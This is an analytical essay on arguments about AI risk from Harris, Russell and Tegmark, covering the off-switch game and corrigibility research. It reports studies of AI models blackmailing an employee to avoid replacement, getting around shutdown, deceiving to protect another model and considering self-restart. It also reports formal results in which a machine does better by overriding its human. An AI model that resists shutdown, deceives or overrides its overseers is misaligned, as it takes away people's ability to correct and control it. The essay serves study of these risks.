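A much better case for the missing premise came nine years later in *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025), an interview with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares explained that nobody writes a language model's goals into its code. The model starts by guessing the next word of a text more or less at random. An automatic process works out which of the model's billions of numbers pushed it towards the right word and which pushed it away, adjusts each slightly, and repeats this on an enormous amount of text. Engineers understand this process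 but not the numbers it produces. When an early Microsoft chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage, the engineers had no line of code they could delete to stop it.

Yudkowsky added that good behavior on a test may not mean much. Imperial China examined candidates for office on Confucian ethics, and the examinations selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear.

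All this is good evidence that developers don't get exactly the behavior they intend. The evidence on whether they can correct it in time is mixed. On Sam Harris's podcast, Tristan Harris described an experiment in which AI models read the emails of a fictional company that planned to replace them. Models from several developers blackmailed an employee in 79 to 96 percent of trials. Anthropic then trained a later model to do this much less, which suggests that developers can fix such faults once they find them. But models have also become better at recognizing tests, so a test that finds no faults is less reassuring than it used to be.

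### Twenty thousand years in a week

Harris also argued that a machine could be overwhelming without being any cleverer than people. He imagined one that was "no smarter than your average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT". Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he concluded that the machine would think about a million times faster as well:

- 1 week × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 weeks, or about 19,200 years, which Harris rounded to 20,000.
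- 6 months × 1,000,000 = 500,000 years.

Harris's multiplication is correct, but his inference from fast circuits to fast thought is as doubtful as it was in Bostrom's talk. Today's language models write roughly a hundred times faster than a person types, far short of a million times.

Even a machine that did think a million times faster would have to wait for physical processes. A two-day experiment on how cells respond to a drug would take about 5,500 years of its thinking time. A factory takes about three months to make an advanced chip, or 250,000 years by the same measure. The machine could use the time to choose its experiments very carefully, and it could replace some of them with simulations, but it couldn't get all the data it needed just by thinking.

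Harris is also counting the years of a single team. Ten researchers working a million times faster would do ten million researcher-years of work in a year. The world already has roughly nine million full-time researchers, so Harris's machine would about double the hours spent on research. It would probably add more than that to the results, because it could follow one line of thought for the equivalent of centuries without explaining it to anyone. This would be one of the most important events in history, but it is very different from being half a million years ahead of everyone else.

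The speed argument works best for tasks that involve little waiting, such as programming, mathematics and persuasion. Most of Harris's later examples are of this kind. In April 2026 he asked how a conversation would go if one person had the equivalent of two weeks to prepare each sentence. Harris (2025), in *Is AI aligned with our human interests?*, a video for the website Big Think, imagined the ten smartest people in a room working a billion times faster, so that they did 32 years of thinking every second. He didn't explain why he had increased the factor a thousandfold.

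### When the machine is safe

Harris then supposed that engineers build a superintelligence that does exactly what they intend the first time. It would design solar-powered machines that can do any physical work for little more than the cost of raw materials. This would end drudgery and most intellectual work, leaving people free to "play Frisbee and give each other massages". But he said that under the present economic and political order, it would probably cause more unemployment and inequality than anyone has ever seen. A few trillionaires would appear on the covers of business magazines while everyone else was "free to starve".

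This warning doesn't depend on the missing premise, so someone who thinks alignment is easy still has to answer it. But it requires that machines replace nearly all paid work, that few people own them, and that governments don't share out the proceeds. It isn't obvious why governments wouldn't, since voters greatly outnumber trillionaires and food would be very cheap to produce in the world Harris described.

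On the podcast, Tristan Harris gave a reason from *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. A government that gets most of its money from oil doesn't depend on its people's work or taxes, so it has less reason to invest in them or listen to them. A government that got most of its money from AI would be in the same position. The curse isn't inevitable, since Norway and Alaska share their oil wealth with the public, but both had elected governments before the oil money arrived.

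Sam Harris has become, if anything, gloomier about this. In *More From Sam* he imagined perfect films that cost $14 to make on a laptop and asked what would happen to everyone who used to work on films. He noted that Americans can't agree on whether a universal basic income would be ethical, and concluded that people would take the best invention possible and "turn it into the worst thing that has ever been invented". Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expressed similar doubts in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

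### The race

Harris argued that a superintelligent machine could wage war with unprecedented power, and that a six-month lead over competitors would amount to a lead of 500,000 years. He called this "a winner-take-all scenario" and asked what the Russians or the Chinese would do if they heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy a superintelligence. He thought that even rumours of such a breakthrough "could cause our species to go berserk".

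Harris derived the size of the lead from the speed arithmetic, so it has the same faults. But a panic only requires governments to believe in the lead. A country that expects its rival to win everything permanently has a reason to attack first, even if it is wrong. In *More From Sam*, Harris guessed that if China had a perfectly obedient superintelligence and the United States knew it, the chance of an American attack would be "50-50".

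Harris used the race to answer people who hoped to make AI safe by connecting it to human brains. He joked that safety concerns about a technology should be "pretty much worked out before you stick it inside your head". He argued that building a superintelligence on its own is easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to join it to a mind, and that companies and governments in a race will do the easier thing first. So far he has been right, since the companies that built today's language models didn't have to wait for progress in brain implants.

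Harris admitted that he had no solution, but he called for "something like a Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the atomic bomb, to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI aligned with human interests. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because it was a secret effort to build a weapon before Germany did, and a nuclear arms race followed. Its physicists could also test their design in the desert before anyone used it, whereas nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence will stay safe once it is too powerful to stop.

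Ten years later the United States and China are at least talking. Their presidents met in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line of communication about AI incidents. The two governments then confirmed that channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but "super intelligence" is only President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Both leaders agreed to use the term, according to the White House as cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026),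 although the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

In November the presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A week later neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

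The incident channel could help with the danger Harris described, because a government that hears an alarming rumour can ask about it before acting. The channel is less useful if the race is winner-take-all, because the leader would then have a strong reason to lie. None of these agreements limits what either country may build. The talks did, however, take less of a shock to start than Harris expected. In April 2026 he had said that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl "might be the best-case scenario", because he could hardly imagine what else would bring the two countries together.

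### What Harris changed his mind about

In the Big Think video, Harris said he used to think autonomous weapons were bad almost by definition. He now thinks they might make fewer mistakes than human soldiers, as self-driving cars may make fewer than human drivers, and that using them could be better than "keeping a monkey in the loop". He is certain that China will try to build them and concluded that "we need to win the arms race", though he still hopes for a world in which countries can leave it. His position conflicts with the understanding that Bessent described.

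It also fits poorly with his own warning. Winning is only worthwhile if the winner can control the machine, and in 2016 Harris thought that a superintelligence might destroy the winner "in the next moment". He seems to see the difficulty, because in the April 2026 episode he asked, "What exactly did we win?" after recalling that America had been first with social media.

Harris said in *Can We Survive AI?* that he had expected laboratories to keep powerful systems off the internet until somebody deliberately decided to release them. Instead, companies released models to millions of people as soon as they were useful. Yudkowsky recalls in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that optimists used to insist nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI directly to the internet. Developers have been less careful than Harris assumed, but they have also had many chances to find faults and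 train them away, where he had expected only one. Harris could reply that his warning about a single chance applied to machines that can change themselves, and that the chances will run out when such machines arrive.

Harris opened the talk by saying that if he had predicted a global famine, nobody would have thought, "I like this TED Talk", but that "death by science fiction" is fun. He admitted that he couldn't summon the right emotion either. He said much the same about fear in December 2025 and April 2026. A lack of fear may explain why people would ignore a real danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real, since people also don't fear harmless things.

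For a while, the public seemed to prove Harris right. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that people had moved on from the subject and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Six months later, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years, and Newport described the "tsunami of media attention" that followed. The reaction showed that people could be frightened, at least for a time, when the warning came from those building the AI.

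## What did Stuart Russell propose in 2017, and does it work?

Harris ended his talk without a solution, and Bostrom offered only the outline of one, a machine that learns what people value. In 2017, Russell proposed a design. He wanted to change his field's standard aim of building machines that pursue whatever objective people give them. He said he could prove that people would be better off with the new kind of machine. The proof is sound, but it assumes a lot about the person who can switch the machine off and about how well the machine understands that person.

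### The coffee and the off switch

Russell asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot works out that it would fail if somebody switched it off, so it disables its off switch. Russell joked that it would also taser the other Starbucks customers who might interfere. He most wanted the audience to remember that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

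Staying switched on is an instrumental goal for this robot, which doesn't fear death but can't carry coffee when it is off. The example is a reply to people who thought a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody had programmed it to value its own survival. Russell added that the objective itself may be wrong, as King Midas's was, and the robot would then resist shutdown in order to pursue the wrong goal.

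The example requires a robot that understands what the switch does, can plan around it, and cares only about coffee. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) focused on the last condition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Staying on may help a machine achieve one goal but conflict with its other goals. A robot that wants both to fetch coffee and to respect people's wishes has a reason to stop when they ask. Russell would probably agree, since he was trying to build roughly that kind of machine.

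### Three principles

Russell proposed three principles for such a machine:

1. Its only objective is to realise human preferences.
2. It doesn't know what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them mainly by observing human choices.

Russell used "preferences" to mean how people would like their lives to be, whether or not those wishes are noble. The machine places no value on its own existence, unlike the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which must protect themselves.

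Russell thought the uncertainty was crucial. A robot that is sure it should fetch coffee treats being switched off as an obstacle, but one that is unsure what people want can reason that a person would switch it off only if it was doing something wrong. The robot aims to avoid doing wrong, even though it doesn't know exactly what that is, so it doesn't disable the switch. If the person switches it off, the robot learns something about her preferences.

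Learning from human choices sounds risky because people often choose badly. Russell replied that the machine would try to understand people's motives rather than copy their behaviour. If a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the machine would help him pay for it rather than start stealing itself.

Working out motives from behaviour is hard, though, as Russell's other example shows. Lee Sedol made a move that lost a game of Go, although he wanted to win. The move is equally consistent with a strong player who wanted to lose and a weaker one who wanted to win. To tell them apart, the machine needs a model of how people think and where they go wrong. Russell called this model "very complicated", and if it is mistaken, more observation won't necessarily correct the machine's conclusions.

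### The off-switch game

The proof Russell mentioned comes from a mathematical model that he and three colleagues had published a few months earlier. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered one robot, one person and one possible action. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, compared with doing nothing. *U* can be negative, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. It has three choices:

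- It can act without asking, which is worth the average value of the action, E[*U*].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the person what it plans to do and letting her press the switch if she objects.

A rational person who knows what she wants allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring therefore yields *U* in the first case and 0 in the second, for an average of E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without deferring, the robot can expect at most max(E[*U*], 0), the better of its other two options. Because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average is never less than E[*U*] or 0, so deferring is never worse than either option.

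Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting alone, because the person removes a 40 percent chance of losing 10. If the robot were certain that the action was worth +10, acting and deferring would both be worth 10, so it would have no incentive to defer. The incentive shrinks from 4 to 0 as the robot becomes more confident that the action is worth +10.

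The result depends on the link between the person's decision and the value of the action. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that answering the robot is no burden to the person. In the example, if considering the question reduced her benefit by more than 4, the robot would serve her better by acting without asking. A household robot that asked before every movement would be very safe, but its owner would soon stop using it.

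### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gets it wrong with probability *e*, so that she sometimes stops a good action or allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring beats acting alone, which is worth 2, only while *e* is below 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. The two numbers match because the possible gain and loss are equally large. In that case, the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 percent sure of itself therefore has reason to override anyone who errs more than one time in a hundred. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

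Russell accepted this consequence. After the talk, TED's Chris Anderson asked him why he didn't just build in a rule that the machine must let any human switch it off. Russell called this "a terrible idea" and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool. The child shouldn't be able to switch off the moving car, so the car has to judge how sensible its passenger is.

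That is clearly right about the car. But compared with a superintelligence, every adult may look like the child in the back seat. Adults still usually know better than anyone else what they want, even when they can't foresee an action's consequences. It is unclear how much weight a machine would give that knowledge if it could predict their choices better than they could.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, showed how little human error it takes for a machine to do better by not asking. He imagined a digital assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 percent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice and doing as she says is worth 40.5 if she is always right. If her answer is misleading more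 than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking, because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average and a correct one saves only 5.

Alice may mumble, lie or deceive herself, so she could easily be wrong 1.2 percent of the time. Neth argued that whether Rob is right to ignore her in that case depends on whether his initial beliefs are reasonable. Designers made machines uncertain about the objective because they couldn't write down the correct one, and the correct initial beliefs about what people want are presumably just as hard to write down. In Neth's most worrying case, adapted from Russell, a machine is confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange, and it goes ahead without asking.

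Thorstad was more optimistic about emergencies. He argued that an urgent request to stop is itself evidence that something terrible may happen, so a machine that cares about people should take it very seriously. For example, suppose an action is almost always worth +10 but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being worth −10,000. On average it is worth about +5. If a person who errs 5 percent of the time then presses the off switch, the chance of disaster rises to nearly 1 in 100. Continuing is now worth about −84 on average, so the machine should stop even though the person is probably mistaken.

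Neth and Thorstad are both right about their own cases. The possible loss is small compared with the possible gain in the hotel example, and enormous in the emergency. The outcome depends on whether the machine recognises a disaster. If it assigns no harm to an orange sky, it will treat a protest from the people below as a mistake, like Alice's refusal.

### When the machine is sure and wrong

Anderson had also asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that the machine is supposed to learn and will become more certain only "as it becomes more correct".

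His reply answers part of the question. A machine whose goal is to realise human preferences has no reason to replace that goal, because doing so would make it worse at achieving it. And if it had learned those preferences perfectly, losing its incentive to defer wouldn't matter much, since it would already be doing what people wanted. But a machine can become certain about those preferences and still be wrong. People want an off switch mainly for that case, when the machine has the least reason to let them use it.

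Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another gap in their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to continue. Russell expected machines to read everything people have written, which would give them plenty of other sources.

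In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens when the designers make a programming error. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general theory behind the off-switch game. Carey's machine has a 10 percent chance of having a plus sign where a minus sign should be. There is a 50 percent chance that people's preferences give a certain action a value of −50. In that case, the faulty machine values the action at +54.

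The person tells the machine to stop, and it learns her exact preferences from the order. But it then puts them into the wrong formula and carries on. This happens 5 percent of the time and, averaged over all cases, loses her 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 when things go well, so she would be better off without the machine, whatever orders she gives.

Carey then hard-coded the machine to shut down on command. The person could now ask for a modest action worth 1 and stop the machine if it did something else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it works only until the machine finds a way to avoid receiving the command. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't help either, because a machine that works properly would then shut down too. If designers instead set the reward to exactly what the machine loses by stopping, even a trivial benefit from dismantling the switch would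 be enough to make the machine dismantle it.

Given Carey's result, Anderson's suggestion has more merit than Russell allowed. Russell's example is a good reason not to let every human operate the switch, but a car could have a switch that only responsible adults can use. That switch would still work if the designers had made a mistake in how the machine understands preferences. Carey wanted safety to depend on something like one small component that engineers can check thoroughly, since a shutdown button is needed when everything else has failed.

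Other researchers have tried to make obedience independent of what the machine believes about people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate objectives in a strict order, so that the machine considers its task only after it has met its safety objectives. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time, so that they gain nothing by resisting shutdown.

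Thorstad objected that Thornley's agents perform worse as a result. In one small simulated world, an agent can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five, which lets it reach more coins. An ordinary agent always presses the button, but the neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could gain. Whether this loss of performance is acceptable depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown in the first place.

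### When the machine knows more

The original game assumes that the person can see everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops this assumption and studies a person and a machine that each know something the other doesn't. It finds that the machine should sometimes bypass the switch even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

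In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the code for the job is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person on version 1.0 has to refuse, because she can't tell harmless old code from new code that would crash her computer. If she is on version 2.0, she agrees. The average result is 1. If the machine instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so she does better when the machine sometimes decides for her.

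If the machine tells her which code it has, she can make the right choice every time, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that she can safely make every decision if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But a superintelligence might know far more than it could explain, and they found that limited communication can make the machine defer less than it would with none. Giving the person more information can also make it defer less. A machine that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

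In this model, bypassing the switch is good for people, because the machine shares their goals and understands the situation correctly. This is a problem for using deference as a test, since an outside observer can't tell whether a machine ignored the switch because it knew better or because it was faulty.

### Whose preferences?

The off-switch game has one person in it, but Russell said in the talk that the machine has to respect everybody's preferences, and that weighing them was probably the hardest part of the problem for an AI researcher. He illustrated this with two jokes. In one, a man has forgotten his wedding anniversary and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening, so his digital assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. In the other, a man comes home hungry and asks his robot to make dinner, but it tells him that people in South Sudan need help more urgently,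 and leaves.

The assistant favours one household at the expense of everyone on the plane, while the robot gives its owner no special weight. Few people want other people's machines to be as loyal as the assistant, and hardly anyone would buy the robot. Russell didn't choose a rule for the cases in between. He said economists, sociologists and moral philosophers had studied the question and that he was looking for their help.

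The argument about the off switch is also weaker if the machine serves everybody. Suppose an action is worth +10 to each of nine neighbours and −10 to the machine's owner. She would rationally press the switch, but the total value is +80, so a machine that adds up everyone's preferences has a reason to stop her. The theorem guarantees deference only to a person whose interests match the machine's objective, and no single person's interests match those of humanity as a whole. A company or government could operate the switch on everybody's behalf, but the design would then depend on how well that institution did so.

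### Do today's models resist shutdown?

The coffee robot was a thought experiment in 2017, but researchers have since tested whether language models behave like it. In the best-known test, by the nonprofit Palisade Research, models solved a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Of the thirteen models in Thorstad's summary of the results, the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept working in roughly nine out of ten trials.

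GPT-5 and o3 almost never resisted shutdown when the researchers told them to allow it. Grok 4 still resisted most of the time, until the researchers told it to put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. After reading the model's reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was trying to finish the maths and didn't know which instruction mattered more. When they made the priority clear, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It did so even when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the maths was done. The researchers saw little evidence of a drive to survive, and they noted that the model often suspected the situation was a puzzle or a trick.

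A critic in the comments on the post thought they had drawn the wrong lesson, since the theory of instrumental goals predicts exactly this behavior, a model avoiding shutdown in order to finish its task. The critic argued that the clear instruction worked because current models are strongly inclined to follow instructions, but that nobody can write one in advance for every harmful shortcut. One of the defenders replied that the experiment gave evidence only that the model would protect a particular task, not that it had a general habit of self-preservation.

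The coffee example supports the critic on this point. Russell's robot also has no general habit of self-preservation, and it disables the switch only to complete one errand. The tests therefore confirm Russell's prediction about machines with a task to finish. They also show that one plain sentence is usually enough to prevent the behaviour, which the example gave no reason to expect. Thorstad's caution about the stakes is also fair. Nobody was in danger in these tests, so they reveal little about what a model would do if continuing its task meant catastrophe.

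Some later behaviour fits the coffee example less well. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models had a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model, with methods that included deception and disabling the shutdown. Protecting it didn't help them with their task, so Russell's reasoning doesn't explain the behaviour. The models may have learned it from human writing, in which people often protect their companions.

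According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, an OpenAI model was assisting a researcher with ordinary work when it read in a chat channel that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside program to restart itself, but dropped the idea. It then wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

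Telling the researcher and waiting for their decision is close to what "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't consider the episode misalignment, but warned that a model that prepares for its own shutdown could make other failures more serious.

### How far training follows the principles

Russell was right that machines would learn about people from what people have written. He joked about a robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Any current chatbot can explain why the robot shouldn't do this. He also thought one such incident would end the domestic robot industry, so companies had a huge incentive to get values right. AI companies have survived many embarrassing failures, and the incentive looks weaker than he hoped.

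Today's methods come closest to Russell's principle of learning from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which resembles Bostrom's approval version, people rate a chatbot's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to score well with that model. The chatbot learns about preferences, but mostly from people's reactions to answers, while Russell wanted machines to learn from the choices people make throughout their lives.

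RLHF departs further from his principle of uncertainty. The second model usually gives each answer a single score, and training pushes the chatbot towards high scores as if they were the real objective. The chatbot may still ask what the user means, because raters liked such questions, but it isn't built to calculate how much it would gain by asking. Garber and colleagues cite work by Shah and others, who prefer Russell's approach because a single system would learn what people want while it acts, and so would have its own reasons to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also warns against models that ignore uncertainty, since a machine without uncertainty won't defer to a person who makes mistakes.

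It isn't clear that the theory describes language models, since, as Neth pointed out, nothing in the transformer design obviously corresponds to choosing the action with the highest expected value. If it doesn't, neither the theorem nor the coffee argument can guarantee whether they will defer or resist, and experiments have to settle the question. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions an early experiment in which Perez and colleagues (2023) gave models questionnaires and found that more RLHF made them more inclined to avoid shutdown. Such answers don't prove that a model has a survival motive, but they count against RLHF as a way to make machines defer.

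Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as maths problems and software tests. Such scores are the fixed objectives that Russell wanted to abandon, and they reward persistence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it improved the model's training, but it also added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.

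## What did Max Tegmark ask for in 2018?

In 2018, Tegmark told the TED audience that the question of whose preferences a machine should serve concerned everyone. Russell had largely left it to other disciplines the year before. Tegmark compared developing AI to a rocket flight, which needs power, steering and a destination, and complained that almost nobody talked about the destination, "not even here at TED".

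He credited the comparison to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had helped set up the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn's version mentioned only acceleration and steering. It appeared in a 2015 press release quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Neither version mentioned brakes, and in 2018 Tegmark didn't ask whether people should stop building such machines, though he did later.

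### Power

Tegmark divided life into three stages according to how much of itself it can redesign. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because they learn nothing during their lifetimes. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can install new "software" such as languages and job skills. Life 3.0, which doesn't exist yet, could redesign its hardware too. He joked that pacemakers and artificial knees may already have made us Life 2.1.

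He then showed a landscape of tasks in which height stands for how hard a task is for AI to do as well as a person, and sea level stands for what AI can do today. The water rises as AI improves, so Tegmark advised people to avoid careers at the waterfront. AGI arrives when the water covers the last peak, so anyone who says there will always be jobs that people do better is saying that AGI will never come.

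The image of computers as water rising over a landscape of human abilities comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) puts arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century.

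Moravec based this on a calculation. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (a billion instructions a second) to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second). He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. A gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022 for about $1,600 does roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, so he was about right on the hardware.

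He was less successful with the map, because AI did not advance in the order it showed. Chatbots could hold a fluent conversation by the end of 2022, well before AI settled famous open problems in mathematics. AI had therefore partly mastered a skill the map placed on a peak while some of the work in the foothills remained beyond it. This makes Tegmark's career advice hard to follow, since people can't easily tell which jobs AI will reach first. In 2018 few illustrators or programmers thought theirs would be among them.

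The landscape image also makes it easy to miss that the feedback behind an intelligence explosion could start well before AGI. Tegmark said that once the water reached AGI, AI would drive most further progress in AI. But AI research is only one peak, and a machine could do it without matching people at other tasks, such as cutting hair.

### The wisdom race

Tegmark was optimistic about the future if people could win what he called the wisdom race, between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which they manage it. In the past, he said, people kept up by learning from mistakes. They invented the fire extinguisher after accidents with fire, and the seat belt and airbag after accidents with cars. He called this "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and AGI, because the first attempt might be the only one.

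That is true of a mistake nobody survives, but most mistakes are smaller. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders took hours to arrive, and afterward Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. People can learn from near misses even with nuclear weapons, as long as the near misses happen before a catastrophe does.

Tegmark's alternative was safety engineering. Before Apollo 11, NASA thought through everything that could go wrong when it put people on top of explosive fuel tanks, and he wanted the same for AGI. This was his answer to people who accused him of scaremongering, and it is a good one, because engineers routinely look for ways a system could fail without being called pessimists.

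Apollo has two problems as a model for AGI, though. One is that NASA also learned from mistakes. In January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and the hatch opened inwards, so they couldn't get out in time. NASA changed the cabin air and the hatch, then flew several uncrewed tests and four crewed missions before the landing. The last of these descended to about 15 kilometres above the Moon. Tegmark could reply that a space programme can survive the loss of a crew, while humanity might not survive the equivalent mistake with a superintelligence. But then planners would have to succeed without the rehearsals that NASA relied on.

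The other problem is that NASA's engineers knew what they were launching. They had drawings of every part and understood the physics, so they could calculate how much stress a tank would bear and build it to bear more. Tallinn has argued for the same kind of safety margin in AI, saying in a Future of Life Institute interview that it would be very useful to increase the margin "before we actually push the button". But an engineer who doesn't know the load can't say how thick to make the wall, and in 2018 nobody could describe the design of an AGI. Tegmark had hoped that progress would take longer and come with more insight. Instead, companies built "humongous black boxes" that worked for reasons their makers barely understood. He called this "the worst-case scenario" in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Keiran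 Harris, not Sam).

Nate Soares of MIRI draws the bleakest conclusion from this. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people build it with anything like today's methods and understanding.

A laboratory can do some Apollo-style planning without a blueprint. It can decide in advance who has the authority to stop a launch and which test results would oblige them to do it. These rules are only as good as the tests, however, and an AI system, unlike a fuel tank, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

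Tegmark's own answer was to make the machines easier to understand. He told Wiblin and Harris that training a black box should be only the first stage, and that the second should be to get the knowledge out and put it into a safer system. According to Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he gave an example in a 2023 TED talk. A neural network learned from examples how to add numbers, an AI tool turned what it had learned into an ordinary program, and a proof checker confirmed that the program adds any two numbers correctly. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it, and this would bring AI much closer to Apollo. But addition has an exact definition, and a proof that a system never harms people would need an equally exact definition of harm. Bostrom had thought it hopeless to write such things in code.

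### Three principles out of 23

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers and others drew up 23 principles for the field. He presented three of them at TED and stated each more strongly than the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) does.

| Subject | Tegmark in the talk | The principle |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Avoid an arms race and lethal autonomous weapons | Avoid an arms race in such weapons |
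| Inequality | Mitigate the income inequality that AI fuels | Share AI's prosperity broadly |
| Safety research | Invest much more in it | Accompany investment in AI with funding for research on beneficial use |

The differences matter in practice. Two countries that each keep a small, stable force of autonomous weapons aren't in an arms race, so they comply with the principle but not with Tegmark's version. On inequality, suppose AI doubles a cleaner's income from $20,000 to $40,000 and raises an investor's from $2 million to $20 million. Both are better off, which was Tegmark's own test of a fair division, but the investor now earns 500 times as much as the cleaner instead of 100 times. A company that spends only a thousandth of its budget on safety still complies with the principle that funding should accompany investment.

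Tegmark introduced safety research by asking who in the audience had ever had a computer crash. Bugs and hackers are a real danger, but he most feared a misaligned AGI. Unlike a crashed computer, it would work very competently, but toward the wrong goal. People drove the West African black rhino to extinction in a similar way, without hating it. He said machines must therefore understand human goals, adopt them, and retain them as they get smarter.

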